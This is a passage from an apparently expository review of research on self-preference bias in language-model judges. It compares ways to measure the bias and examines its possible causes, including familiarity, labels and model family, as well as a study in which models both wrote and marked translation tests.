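An excess also affects results only in comparisons where the judge is wrong and its opponent is right. If those make up 5% of comparisons, an excess of 20 points raises the judge's win rate by one point. If a test is hard enough that they make up 30%, the same excess raises it by six points. This kind of bias therefore distorts results most on hard tests, which builders now want.

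Jin and colleagues found much stronger favouritism with medical images, but their judges saw one wrong answer at a time. In the baseline test, the judge always saw the right answer beside the wrong one, which may make a familiar mistake easier to reject.

The method assumes that the two wrong answers are equally wrong. But one may contain a subtle slip and the other obvious nonsense, and a judge can prefer the subtle slip without bias. A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because it repeats the same mistake when grading but detects the other model's mistake. The researchers checked this by keeping only other models' answers that gave the same wrong result as the judge's own. The findings were consistent with the main ones, though less precise.

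The match is harder to trust when no program can check the answers. For news summaries, where Panickssery and colleagues had found self-preference, GPT-5 decided which summary in each pair was worse. GPT-4 voted for its own losing summaries 47% to 49% of the time and for other models' losing summaries 67% to 70% of the time. In the second case, it disagreed with GPT-5 more often than random guessing would. Those summaries came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and may have lost narrowly or for reasons that GPT-4 did not share. The results weaken the original finding, but they don't establish that GPT-4 is strongly biased against itself, as its votes suggest at face value.

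### Does reasoning first remove the bias?

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers much less often when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's harmful rate fell from 57% to 19%. A model that works through both solutions is more likely to find its own error, so one would expect this drop if the judge had simply become more accurate.

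The judge may still have favoured its own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* repeated the experiment with its baseline, and Qwen2.5-7B's excess in mathematics was 18.9 points with reasoning and 9.4 without. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 18.4 with reasoning and −2.8 without. The increase is uncertain because the two conditions covered different numbers of wrong answers (122 and 28 for the 14B model), but these results give no sign that reasoning removed the preference.

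### Comparing the judge with a gold judgement

Most uses of model judges involve questions with no checkable answer, such as which of two replies is more helpful. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced the answer key with a gold judgement, the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. None of the three was among the models under test. Their measure, the DBG score, is a simple subtraction:

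DBG score = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold win rate for the same answers

The reasoning starts from a standard model of paired comparisons. If δ is the quality gap between the judge's answer and another, and b is the judge's bias towards its own, the judge chooses its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ converts log-odds into a probability. An unbiased judge would choose that answer with probability σ(δ). The difference between these probabilities is zero when b is zero.

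On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while the Llama model gave Qwen 50.0%. The gold judges gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 and Llama's is +4.5. Without the gold judgement, comparing the two models' own verdicts would make Qwen look slightly too generous to itself.

Those two scores add up to the own-model premium of 2.3 points, which does not depend on the gold judges. The gold judges only affect how the premium is split between the two models, so a small error on their part can change which model looks biased. If they had put Qwen at 52% instead of 54.5%, Qwen's score would be +0.3 and Llama's +2.0.

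The gold judges are probably not accurate enough to separate bias from quality when the total is this small. On 100 AlpacaEval requests, they gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a win rate of 66% over the 8B version, and human annotators gave it 63%. The two disagreed on 26 of the 100 individual verdicts, so the 95% interval for the gold judges' average error runs from about −7 to +13 points, much wider than the DBG scores of most large models.

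A second weakness affects small models far more. A judge that cannot tell good answers from bad will give itself about half the wins, however bad its answers are. The formula in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* makes this clear by splitting the difference between the judge's win rate and the true one into undeserved credit and unrecognised merit:

difference = share of losing answers × chance of choosing them − share of winning answers × chance of rejecting them

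A model that deserves to win 8% of the time and judges by flipping a coin would have a difference of 0.92 × 0.5 − 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.42, or 42 points, without any preference for itself. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model, had a DBG score of 41.7 when compared with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The later study reused the released answers and found that Qwen2.5-0.5B was guessing.

| Judge, compared with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | DBG score | Vote for own losing answer | Excess over other models' losing answers |
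|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | +41.7 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | +2.1 | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | +2.6 | 22.3% | +11.9 |

Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models show less self-preference, but after controlling for poor judging, larger models show more. The larger Qwen models chose their own losing answers less often, but a larger share of those choices was specific to their own answers and not explained by poor judging. The same pattern appeared in mathematics, where the excess was largest for Qwen2.5-72B.

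Guessing can also hide a bias. A strong model that deserves 92% of the wins but sometimes guesses will give itself fewer, and real favouritism may only bring the figure back up. A win rate near 100% can hide a bias too, because it has little room to rise. QwQ-32B gave itself 93.0% of the wins when the gold judges gave it 92.4%, and that 0.6-point gap corresponds to more than two points for a model with a win rate of 50%.

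### Adjusting for human scores with a regression

The methods so far compare two answers at a time. Many judges instead give each answer a mark, and then leniency matters too. Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted a regression in which a judge's mark is a sum:

mark = constant + judge's leniency + sensitivity × human score + self term + family term + adjustment for the criterion + noise

The self term applies only when the judge marks its own answer, and the family term only when it marks an answer from another model in its family. Judges differ in sensitivity, because one may spread its marks widely while another gives nearly everything a high mark. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a self term of 0.25, and its leniency and the other adjustments are zero. If people score both its own answer and one from another family at 0.5, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40.

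To estimate these terms, the team collected nine models' answers to 596 prompts, 5,364 in all. Three trained annotators scored each answer on up to six criteria, such as completeness and logical correctness, and the same nine models marked the answers too. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, the older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly on faithfulness to the source. The positive terms were small, but so were the differences between models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about 0.02 apart, roughly the size of the self-bias.

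A regression can control for answer quality only as far as the human scores capture it, and those scores were noisy. The annotators' agreement averaged 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was low partly because most answers got high scores, which depresses the statistic. All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time.

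Noise in the human scores makes a regression underestimate how closely a judge follows quality, and the regression can then mistake some of the effect of quality for self-preference. Suppose a judge's answers are 0.10 better than the others, and its scores truly rise by 0.8 for each unit of quality. Its answers then deserve an advantage of 0.08. If noise halves the estimated sensitivity to 0.4, the regression attributes only 0.04 of that advantage to quality and the other 0.04 to self-preference, which is twice the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The error grows with the judge's lead in quality over the other models, so it would affect strong judges most.

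The team's checks are somewhat reassuring. Similar biases appeared when the team replaced the human scores with other models' marks, and again when it controlled for length in the regression. Leaving out the two weakest models shrank the estimates slightly, as one would expect if the self term partly reflected some unmeasured quality, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured themselves significantly. The results still depend on the assumption that people and judges like the same things. If a judge values a thorough tone that people do not care about, and its own answers have that tone, this preference will appear as self-bias in the regression.

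### Keeping only pairs of equal quality

Another approach is to discard every comparison with a clear winner. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 questions. Two stronger judges, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored the 2,000 answers from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Asked about cleaning a showerhead, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking both recommended soaking it in a bag of vinegar, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

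The bias is the rate at which a judge picks itself in equal pairs, minus a baseline calculated from answers by other models:

bias = rate of choosing own answer − baseline without own answers

The baseline is meant to remove general habits, such as choosing whichever answer comes first. To be included, a judge also had to identify the better answer in at least 80 of 100 pairs whose scores differed by 2.5 points or more. This excludes models like Qwen2.5-0.5B that look neutral or biased only because they guess.

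Equal pairs show what a judge does when both answers are good, which tests with right and wrong answers leave out. Yang and colleagues report that stronger models were often no less biased than weaker ones and sometimes more biased. Their measure is negative when a judge undervalues its own answers. The scoring stage cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators.

The test is weakest in how it decides that two answers are "equal". The two scoring judges differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, and were within 0.25 points of each other only 48% of the time. If their errors are independent, the difference between two averaged scores has a typical error of about half a point, twice the width of the band for "equal". Three experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs. That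 is respectable for a sample that deliberately favoured close calls, but it still leaves about a fifth of the labels in dispute.

When two answers have the same noisy score, the one from the better model is better on average. Suppose one model's answers are typically worth 9 and another's 8, and both receive 8.5 for the same question. The first score is probably a little too low and the second a little too high. The correlation of 0.66 between the two judges suggests that about a fifth of the variation in their averaged scores is noise, which makes the best guesses about 8.6 and 8.4. The stronger model therefore has some reason to prefer its own answer. This could explain at least part of the larger bias in strong models, unless the baseline uses other answers from equally strong models.

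### Marking against a rubric

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with a list of separate items. For the showerhead question, a judge might check whether the answer names a cleaning agent, gives a soaking time and warns about damage to the finish. Because each decision is narrower, the judge's overall preference for an answer should affect it less.

When Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers one quality at a time, self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% but did not disappear. Pombal and colleagues (2026) also found that some judges still favoured themselves when they marked answers item by item.

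A rubric sets the standard, but the judge still decides whether an answer meets it. Where a program or a person can check the rubric's items independently, researchers can measure favouritism as they would with wrong answers. If a judge passes 30 of 100 unmet items in its own answers and 20 of 100 comparable unmet items in other models' answers, it favours its own answers by ten percentage points.

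### Choosing a method

| Method | What it holds constant | What can still look like bias | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | Which answer is right | Inability to judge hard questions | As a first look, when a key or program can settle the answer |
| Another model's wrong answer | The question, the right answer and the fact of being wrong | A more convincing mistake | When the judge has made enough mistakes, ideally over a hundred, and other models have failed the same questions |
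| Gold judgement | Quality as a separate panel sees it | Guessing, and errors by the panel | On open-ended questions, with judges that have passed a screening test |
| Regression | Human score, leniency and sensitivity | Quality or tastes that the human scores miss | When several judges give marks and reliable human scores exist |
| Equal-quality pairs | Measured quality, within a narrow band | True differences hidden by noisy scores | When comparing many judges cheaply, if their general ability is similar |
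| Rubric marking | The list of things to check | Lenient reading of each item | To reduce bias, or to measure it when the items are checkable |

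## Does the judge favour itself, its relatives or a familiar style?

Judges favour answers from related models as well as their own, so replacing a judge with a sibling (another model from the same family) can leave much of the bias in place. Familiar wording is a likely reason, because judges tend to prefer text they find easy to predict, and they tend to find their siblings' text easy to predict. Judges also give higher marks to work that the prompt describes as their own, whoever produced it. No experiment has yet shown how much of ordinary self-preference comes from each cause.

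The cause determines which precaution works.

| What the judge favours | Using a sibling as judge | Hiding the author | Rewriting all answers in one style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work labelled as its own | Removes the bias if the label names one exact model | Removes the bias | Has no effect |
| Text it recognises as its own | Removes the bias unless the sibling also claims the text | Has no effect | Reduces the bias |
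| Text in a familiar style | Leaves much of the bias | Has no effect | Reduces the bias |
| Content, such as shared opinions or mistakes | Leaves much of the bias | Has no effect | Has little effect |

A judge from the same family as the model it grades can also make the bias harder to see. The extra marks it gives that model fall outside the diagonal of the role-swap matrix, so they raise the baseline and shrink the own-model premium.

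### Does the judge recognise its own text?

In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues proposed that judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. They showed each model two summaries of a news article, one of them its own, and asked in separate prompts which it had written and which it preferred. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

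The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to pick out their own summaries. On XSUM, one of two news datasets, GPT-3.5's recognition score rose from 0.54 to 0.90, and its preference for its own summaries rose from 0.58 to 0.90. Both scores are average confidences, with 0.5 as neutral. Across the fine-tuned models, preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. Llama 2 fits the account less well. The paper's text reports over 90% accuracy for both models after training, but its appendix gives Llama 2 a recognition score of only 0.45 on XSUM.

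As a control, the researchers trained the models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These models fell on the same line, which the researchers took as support for their explanation, but the result may instead be a reason to doubt it. After GPT-3.5 was trained to pick the longer summary on the other collection, CNN/DailyMail, its score for its own summaries there was 0.17 when the question was about authorship and 0.19 when it was about preference. The model probably kept picking the longer summary whichever question it was asked. A model trained to pick its own summary may likewise keep picking it when the question changes from authorship to preference, since both prompts show two summaries and ask for a "1" or a "2".

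In later work that did not depend on fine-tuning, Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each output (*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). They measured self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means none. On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. This fits the idea that judges favour outputs because they recognise them, but a judge might instead claim outputs because it thinks they are good.

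### Does it prefer text it could have predicted?

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it, because the text is familiar. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it, and

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

If a model gives every token in an answer a probability of one half, its perplexity on that answer is 2, and if the probability is one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. A model's own output usually has low perplexity, because the model built it from tokens it gave a high probability.

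Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri tested this explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared, and grouped the pairs by the difference in the answers' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the judge. Four of the six judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For four of the six, win rates at the same difference in perplexity were also similar whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer, so authorship seemed to have little further effect.

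The study could not test the theory on GPT-4, which had shown the strongest self-preference, because its perplexity figures were not available. The results for one of the smaller judges, Oasst-pythia-12b, also fit the theory poorly. It favoured predictable text more than people did, and its own answers were more predictable to it than other models' answers, yet its self-preference score was slightly negative. Familiarity can therefore influence a judge without making it favour its own answers overall.

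Pombal and colleagues compared judges' own outputs with other models' outputs in the same quarter of the perplexity range. In the most predictable quarter, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on medical ones. Familiarity might therefore explain most of the bias on medical tasks but much less of it on programming tasks. But a quarter of the range is wide, so a judge's own outputs could still be more predictable than the others within it.

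### What a label does

Chae, Kim and colleagues removed each model's wording from the comparison in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose 20 story constraints from a fixed list of 200, and repeated the task 30 times. The constraints were already written, so a selection reflected a model's choices but not its style. A simple classifier still identified the right model for 51% of the selections, compared with 10% by chance.

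All ten models then marked all 300 selections on a seven-point scale, with no indication of who had made each one. The first column of figures below gives each judge's average mark for its own selections minus its average mark for the other models' selections. The last two columns, from a second experiment, show how much adding a label changed the marks.

| Judge | Own minus others, no labels | Change when labelled "your own" | Change when labelled "another language model" |
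|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

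Much of the gap in the first column reflects quality. Nearly every judge, including Kimi itself, gave Kimi high marks. After the researchers adjusted for quality and severity, an average self-preference of 0.18 points remained. It fell to 0.003 when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything the same marks. When they kept all ten judges and allowed the bias to differ between them, the average was again 0.18, with an interval from −0.08 to +0.44, and the biases varied widely. The data therefore show no clear average bias, but they don't rule out a modest one or larger biases in particular judges.

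In the second experiment, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had given almost the same mark. They then showed each selection under both labels, one of which was false. The average marks were as follows.

| Who made the selection | Labelled "your own" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

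With only truthful labels, a researcher would see marks of 4.92 and 4.48 and could not tell whether the label or the content caused the difference. Swapping the labels shows that the label changes the mark by about 0.43 points in both rows, while the true author changes it by no more than 0.02 in either column. The true author's effect had to be small, because the researchers had chosen pairs that the judge already marked alike. The experiment therefore shows that labels matter, but it is not evidence that content never does.

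All ten judges gave higher marks under the "your own" label than under the other label, including those that had given themselves lower marks when there were no labels. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the most negative gap in the first experiment and the largest response to labels in the second.

When the same method was used on 90 research proposals, labelling a proposal "your own" raised its overall mark by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The label made the proposal seem more novel and exciting but lowered its mark for feasibility. It may change what a judge expects of a proposal as well as how generously the judge marks it.

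Labels with real model names give less consistent results. Panickssery and colleagues tried them in 2024 and got these scores for GPT-4's preference for its own summaries.

| News collection | No names | Correct names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

On XSUM, GPT-4 preferred whichever summary was labelled with its name. Without names, it judged almost as it did with the correct names, as the recognition theory predicts. On CNN/DailyMail, it still preferred its own summary when that summary was labelled with another model's name. Judges may also react to a real name's reputation, which Chae and colleagues avoided by naming nobody. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the study of medical answers, revealing every author's name slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 places in the ranking. The judges may not have recognised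 their own names.

Most judges see no label, so a label effect matters in ordinary marking only if a judge guesses authorship. If a guess had as strong an effect as a label, and a judge attributed to itself 60% of its own selections and 40% of the others', its own selections would gain 0.2 × 0.43, or about 0.09 points.

Chae and colleagues also argue that their first experiment counts against the familiarity explanation, since each judge's own selections should have been familiar to it. This is a weak test because the explanation concerns predictable wording, and the experiment removed each model's wording.

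### Models from the same family

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, looked for bias between related models in four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements. They state that no judge marked its own answers.

A judge awards one point in each comparison, so no judge can be more lenient than another. A family's lift is the share of points it gets from its own judge minus the average share it gets from the other three judges.

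| Family | Share from its own family's judge | Average share from the other judges | Lift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Rounding makes Llama's lift differ slightly from the gap between its shares. The average lift was 6.7 points, with an interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Comparing what each judge gave its own family and the others would have been misleading. On that measure, Qwen's judge looked heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi's looked neutral, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

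Quality does not seem to explain the lifts. When the researchers added human verdicts on 248 of the pairs to their statistical model, the family effect did not shrink. But those verdicts were noisy, as the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the 400 pairs they labelled.

The judges were also inconsistent, changing their choice in 55% of cases when the answers appeared in the opposite order. These cases counted as draws, which makes any preference look smaller. Among the consistent cases the average lift was 21 points, but this is a poor estimate for judges in general because those cases are a selected group in which Qwen's more consistent judge carries more weight.

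Familiarity again appears to be involved. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for other answers, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. Coming from the judge's family raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35% before the researchers allowed for this difference and by about 12% afterwards, a fall of 61% on the log-odds scale.

Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Predictability and family are so closely correlated that adjusting for one removes part of the other's effect, whatever the cause of the bias. An answer may also be predictable to a judge because it is good. They measured only the first 400 characters of each answer, so some of the remaining 12% could be due to familiarity they missed.

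Similar patterns appear in models that handle images. *MLLM‑as‑a‑Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) analyses 1.29 million scores for captions from 12 models and finds that models in some families favour one another. The researchers suggest that reused components may partly explain this, including the connectors between a model's image and language processing.

### Relatives through training data

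Two models from different developers can be closely related if one learned from text that the other wrote. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues trained student models on text written by another model, then tested whether judges related to that model favoured the students. They call this bias preference leakage. A higher preference leakage score means more favouritism.

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training text | Average leakage score |
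|---|---|
| They are the same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge and reused the same instructions | 19.3% |
| They belong to the same series in one family | 8.9% |
| They belong to different series in one family | 2.8% |

The judge had not written the answers in any of these cases, so a rule against self-marking would have allowed all of them. The bias was much stronger between closely related models. A judge from a different series showed about an eighth as much leakage as the writer itself, and one from the same series showed more than a third as much. Pairing two sizes of one release is therefore probably worse than pairing two generations released years apart, and pairing the judge with another company's model may be worse than either if that model learned from the judge's output.

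Shared training data can also make bias look smaller. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations. When these two models judged each other, their self-preference scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions their developers had trained for chat. The two models may have come to write alike. If so, each would favour the other as much as itself, and both might still mark a third model unfairly.

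### Controls that follow

Hiding authorship takes very little effort. Researchers should remove model names and any sentence that reveals which model wrote an answer, and should not call a text "your previous answer" when asking a model to mark it. This removes the effect of labels, but the judges of medical answers still favoured their own, even though they saw no names and were told not to guess who had written each answer.

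Rewriting every answer in one style tests whether wording causes the bias. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite answers from the base versions of Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B in an "attractive" style. The larger model's self-preference score fell from 3.3 to 1.4 points, and the smaller one's from 18.7 to 7.2.

The rewriter may have changed more than the style. These DBG scores depend on the gold judges' verdicts as well as the judge's own. If the 8B model was guessing and gave itself half the wins, the gold judges must have given it 31.3% of them before rewriting and 42.8% afterwards. A rewriter that improved the weaker model's answers could therefore produce the same fall in the score without making the judge any fairer. The researchers checked that the overall meaning of the larger Llama chat model's answers stayed similar, but that check could miss a corrected number or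 a repaired argument.

A rewriter also leaves its own style on every answer, and judges from the same model family may favour that style. Chae and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to rewrite the research proposals. It was not a judge, but Claude Opus 4.7, from the same family, was. It is safer to use a rewriter from outside the tested families, confirm on checkable questions that rewriting doesn't make right answers wrong or wrong answers right, and report the marks for the original answers too.

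Researchers need at least two models per developer to separate self-preference from family preference, because otherwise the only answers from a judge's family are its own. With two, each judge marks its own answers, its sibling's and those of other developers' models. Suppose that, after adjusting for quality and leniency, a judge gives its own answers six points more than outsiders' answers, and its sibling's five points more. If the sibling favours its relatives to the same degree, using it as the judge instead would remove only about one of the six points.

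For the final ranking, the simplest protection is to let only unrelated judges decide each comparison. For example, Qwen and Yi could compare Gemma with Llama. A balanced panel, with one judge from each family, is a weaker safeguard because families with larger lifts still gain more from it. In Awuni and colleagues' data, a panel with one judge from the same family as one of the two contestants disagreed with the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. No panel of models can remove a preference that all of them share, such as a general preference for model-written text.

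Researchers should also record how predictable each answer, taken as a whole, is to each judge. With an open model, this takes one extra pass over the text. Providers of closed models often don't release the necessary probabilities, and an open model from the same family is only a rough substitute. A large gap in predictability between answers from models related to the judge and answers from unrelated models is a reason to try a judge from another family, even if the current judge has never graded its own answers.

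## What happens when one model both writes the test and marks it?

A model that both writes a test and marks it tends to rank itself first, at least in languages it writes poorly. In the main experiment, by Xu and colleagues, three leading models of 2025 all ranked themselves first when translating into English. Holding both roles improved a model's position by an average of 0.37 places in a ranking of three, compared with 0.35 for marking alone and 0.15 for writing alone. These figures don't show that the combined effect is larger than the two separate effects added together, although Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases compound. When the models wrote in English, the advantage almost disappeared.

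### Three conditions

The experiment, published in September 2025 and since revised, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The models translated from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish into English, and from English into Bemba and Aymara. Each model wrote 200 texts per direction, with randomly chosen topics and styles, and all three translated every text.

| Condition | Who writes the texts | Who marks the translations |
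|---|---|---|
| Writing only | Each model in turn | MetricX-QE, a trained metric that needs no reference translation |
| Marking only | People (200 texts from the FLORES-200 collection) | Each model in turn |
| Both | Each model in turn | The model that wrote the texts |

The models marked translations from 1 to 6. To put all three conditions on one scale, the researchers converted the scores for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged them. They then calculated

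self-bias = model's rank in its own test − average of its ranks in the other two models' tests

A negative self-bias means that a model ranks itself better than its rivals rank it. Claude's average rank was 1.123 in its own test, 1.564 in Gemini's and 1.782 in GPT's, so its self-bias is 1.123 minus the rivals' average of 1.673, or −0.550. This matches the published figure for the "both" condition, so the rankings came from models that both wrote and marked the tests. The definition is based on one in *Pride and Prejudice*, a paper by Xu, Zhu and colleagues on models that revise their work using their own feedback.

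The results for translation into English, averaged over the four languages, were as follows.

| Condition | Gemini | GPT | Claude | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 | −0.152 |
| Marking only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 | −0.349 |
| Sum of the two | −0.426 | −0.682 | −0.396 | −0.501 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 | −0.368 |

Biases of this size could change the winner because the models were close. When each model was ranked only on its rivals' tests, Gemini had an average rank of 1.48, GPT 1.52 and Claude 1.67, so a gain of a quarter to half a place was enough to put any of them first.

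### Do the biases amplify each other?

Xu and colleagues base their claim that the biases compound on the difference between the first and last rows, which was statistically significant for every model. Since judges favour themselves, that difference would also appear if the biases simply added together.

If the biases amplified each other, the last row should exceed the sum of the first two. It does for Claude, but not for Gemini or GPT, which had smaller biases when they both wrote and marked the test than when they only marked it. On average, the combined bias was about a quarter smaller than the sum, which, taken at face value, suggests that the two biases overlap.

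That conclusion is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues warn that the marking-only condition is not directly comparable with the others. Its texts came from people and may be easier or harder to mark. Converting scores to ranks causes another problem. A model choosing a whole number from 1 to 6 often gives several translations the same mark, while MetricX-QE gives finer scores and should produce few ties. An advantage of 0.15 places under MetricX-QE may therefore be smaller under a model's marks, because translations that differ only slightly in quality often tie. In that case the sum in the table is too large, and the shortfall could be an artefact.

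Evidence is missing on how one model marks translations of another model's texts. Suppose GPT and Claude marked the translations of everybody's texts, and Gemini gained 0.15 places on the texts it had written. If Gemini then marked the same translations and its gain from having written a text were again 0.15, the biases would add up. If the gain were 0.30, marking would have amplified the advantage from writing, and the interaction would be the difference between the two gains, 0.15.

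The "both" condition covers nine of the 27 combinations of writer, translator and marker. Covering the other 18 would require only more marking. In each direction, the three models have produced 1,800 translations of one another's texts, and each model has marked 600 of them. Having each model mark the rest would take 3,600 more judgements per direction.

*Zero-shot Benchmarking* (2025), an earlier study from which Xu and colleagues took their prompts, shows that this is practical. It has several models write tests and seven models mark them, in nearly every pairing, and reports how often each pairing puts models in the right order. In one of its tables, four models appear in both roles. They averaged 82.5% accuracy when marking their own tests and 82.8% when marking one another's. This suggests that letting a model mark its own test does little harm to rankings in general, but the averages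 could hide a judge's favouritism towards itself, which would affect only the few comparisons that include that judge.

### Ties let leniency back in

Converting scores to ranks normally removes the effect of a judge's leniency, but not when there are ties. A generous judge that gives three translations a 6 ranks all of them first, while a stricter judge might rank them first, second and third.

Without ties, the three models' ranks would always add up to 6. In the "both" condition, the average ranks add up to 4.31 in Gemini's test, 4.51 in GPT's and 4.09 in Claude's, so ties must have been common. Claude's test gave the best ranks overall, so some of Claude's apparent self-bias arises because it scores all three models leniently.

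The other ranks can be used to estimate how Gemini would have ranked itself without bias. GPT's test gave Gemini an average rank of 1.509. Gemini's test ranked Claude 0.218 places better than GPT's did, so if it had favoured Gemini by the same amount, Gemini's rank would have been about 1.291. The same calculation using Claude's test instead of GPT's gives 1.476. The average of the two estimates is 1.38, but Gemini ranked itself at 1.222, about 0.16 places better.

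| | Gemini | GPT | Claude | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published self-bias | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 | −0.37 |
| After removing general leniency | −0.16 | −0.43 | −0.51 | −0.37 |

The correction reduces Gemini's bias by more than a third and increases GPT's by almost half. These separate figures are still rough, since the two ways of calculating each one differ by almost 0.2 places. The average is the safest number in the experiment because the correction does not change it. It equals the own-model premium with the sign reversed, and leniency cancels out of that premium. With actual marks, a regression like the one by Spiliopoulou and colleagues could estimate each judge's leniency directly.

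### Rival models as the standard of truth

The formula treats a model's average rank in its rivals' tests as its true rank. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that rivals have biases too, and that human judgements in these languages would help separate self-preference from real differences in quality. All three models were among the best at WMT25, a translation competition with human rankings, but those rankings don't show which model was best on these texts.

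A model's measured self-bias also depends on how much its rivals favour themselves. If ranks are untied and a judge moves itself up by 0.2 places, the other two models fall by an average of 0.1 places each. When all three judges do this, each model's measured self-bias is −0.3, although each judge has raised itself by only 0.2. The inflation shrinks with more models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* used a similar measure with eight judges of medical answers, where the same effect would inflate self-bias by only a seventh. All eight favoured themselves, including some whose answers ranked among the weakest.

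Comparing models with one another cannot reveal a taste they all share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) adds human marks to a similar check. Three models answered the same questions. For each answer, the study calculates how far a judge's mark is from that judge's average for the three, then subtracts the same figure for the human. From this difference it subtracts the equivalent difference for judges from other families. No family favoured its own answers by more than 0.03 standard deviations. But if all the judges marked the same answers, the human's mark appears in both differences and cancels, so the result still only compares models with one another.

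In the writing-only condition, MetricX-QE scored every translation, so the results do not depend on rival models' marks. Xu and colleagues describe the metric as independent of the models under test, but it was a Google submission, according to its paper, and Gemini is also a Google model. Two of the metric's creators, Markus Freitag and Daniel Deutsch, also worked on the self-bias study.

This connection would distort the results only if the metric favoured Gemini's translations specifically on Gemini's texts, because a general preference for Gemini's translations would cancel out. There is no sign of this in the results, since GPT had about twice Gemini's bias in this condition, although another table in the paper puts Gemini at −0.17. Repeating the test with a metric from another organisation, or with people who read Bemba, would settle whether the metric is biased in this way.

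### Why a model's own texts might suit it

Xu and colleagues propose that models writing in an unfamiliar language rely on a small set of words and phrases. This set differs from model to model, so each model translates its own texts better than other models do. It may also recognise its own patterns when marking.

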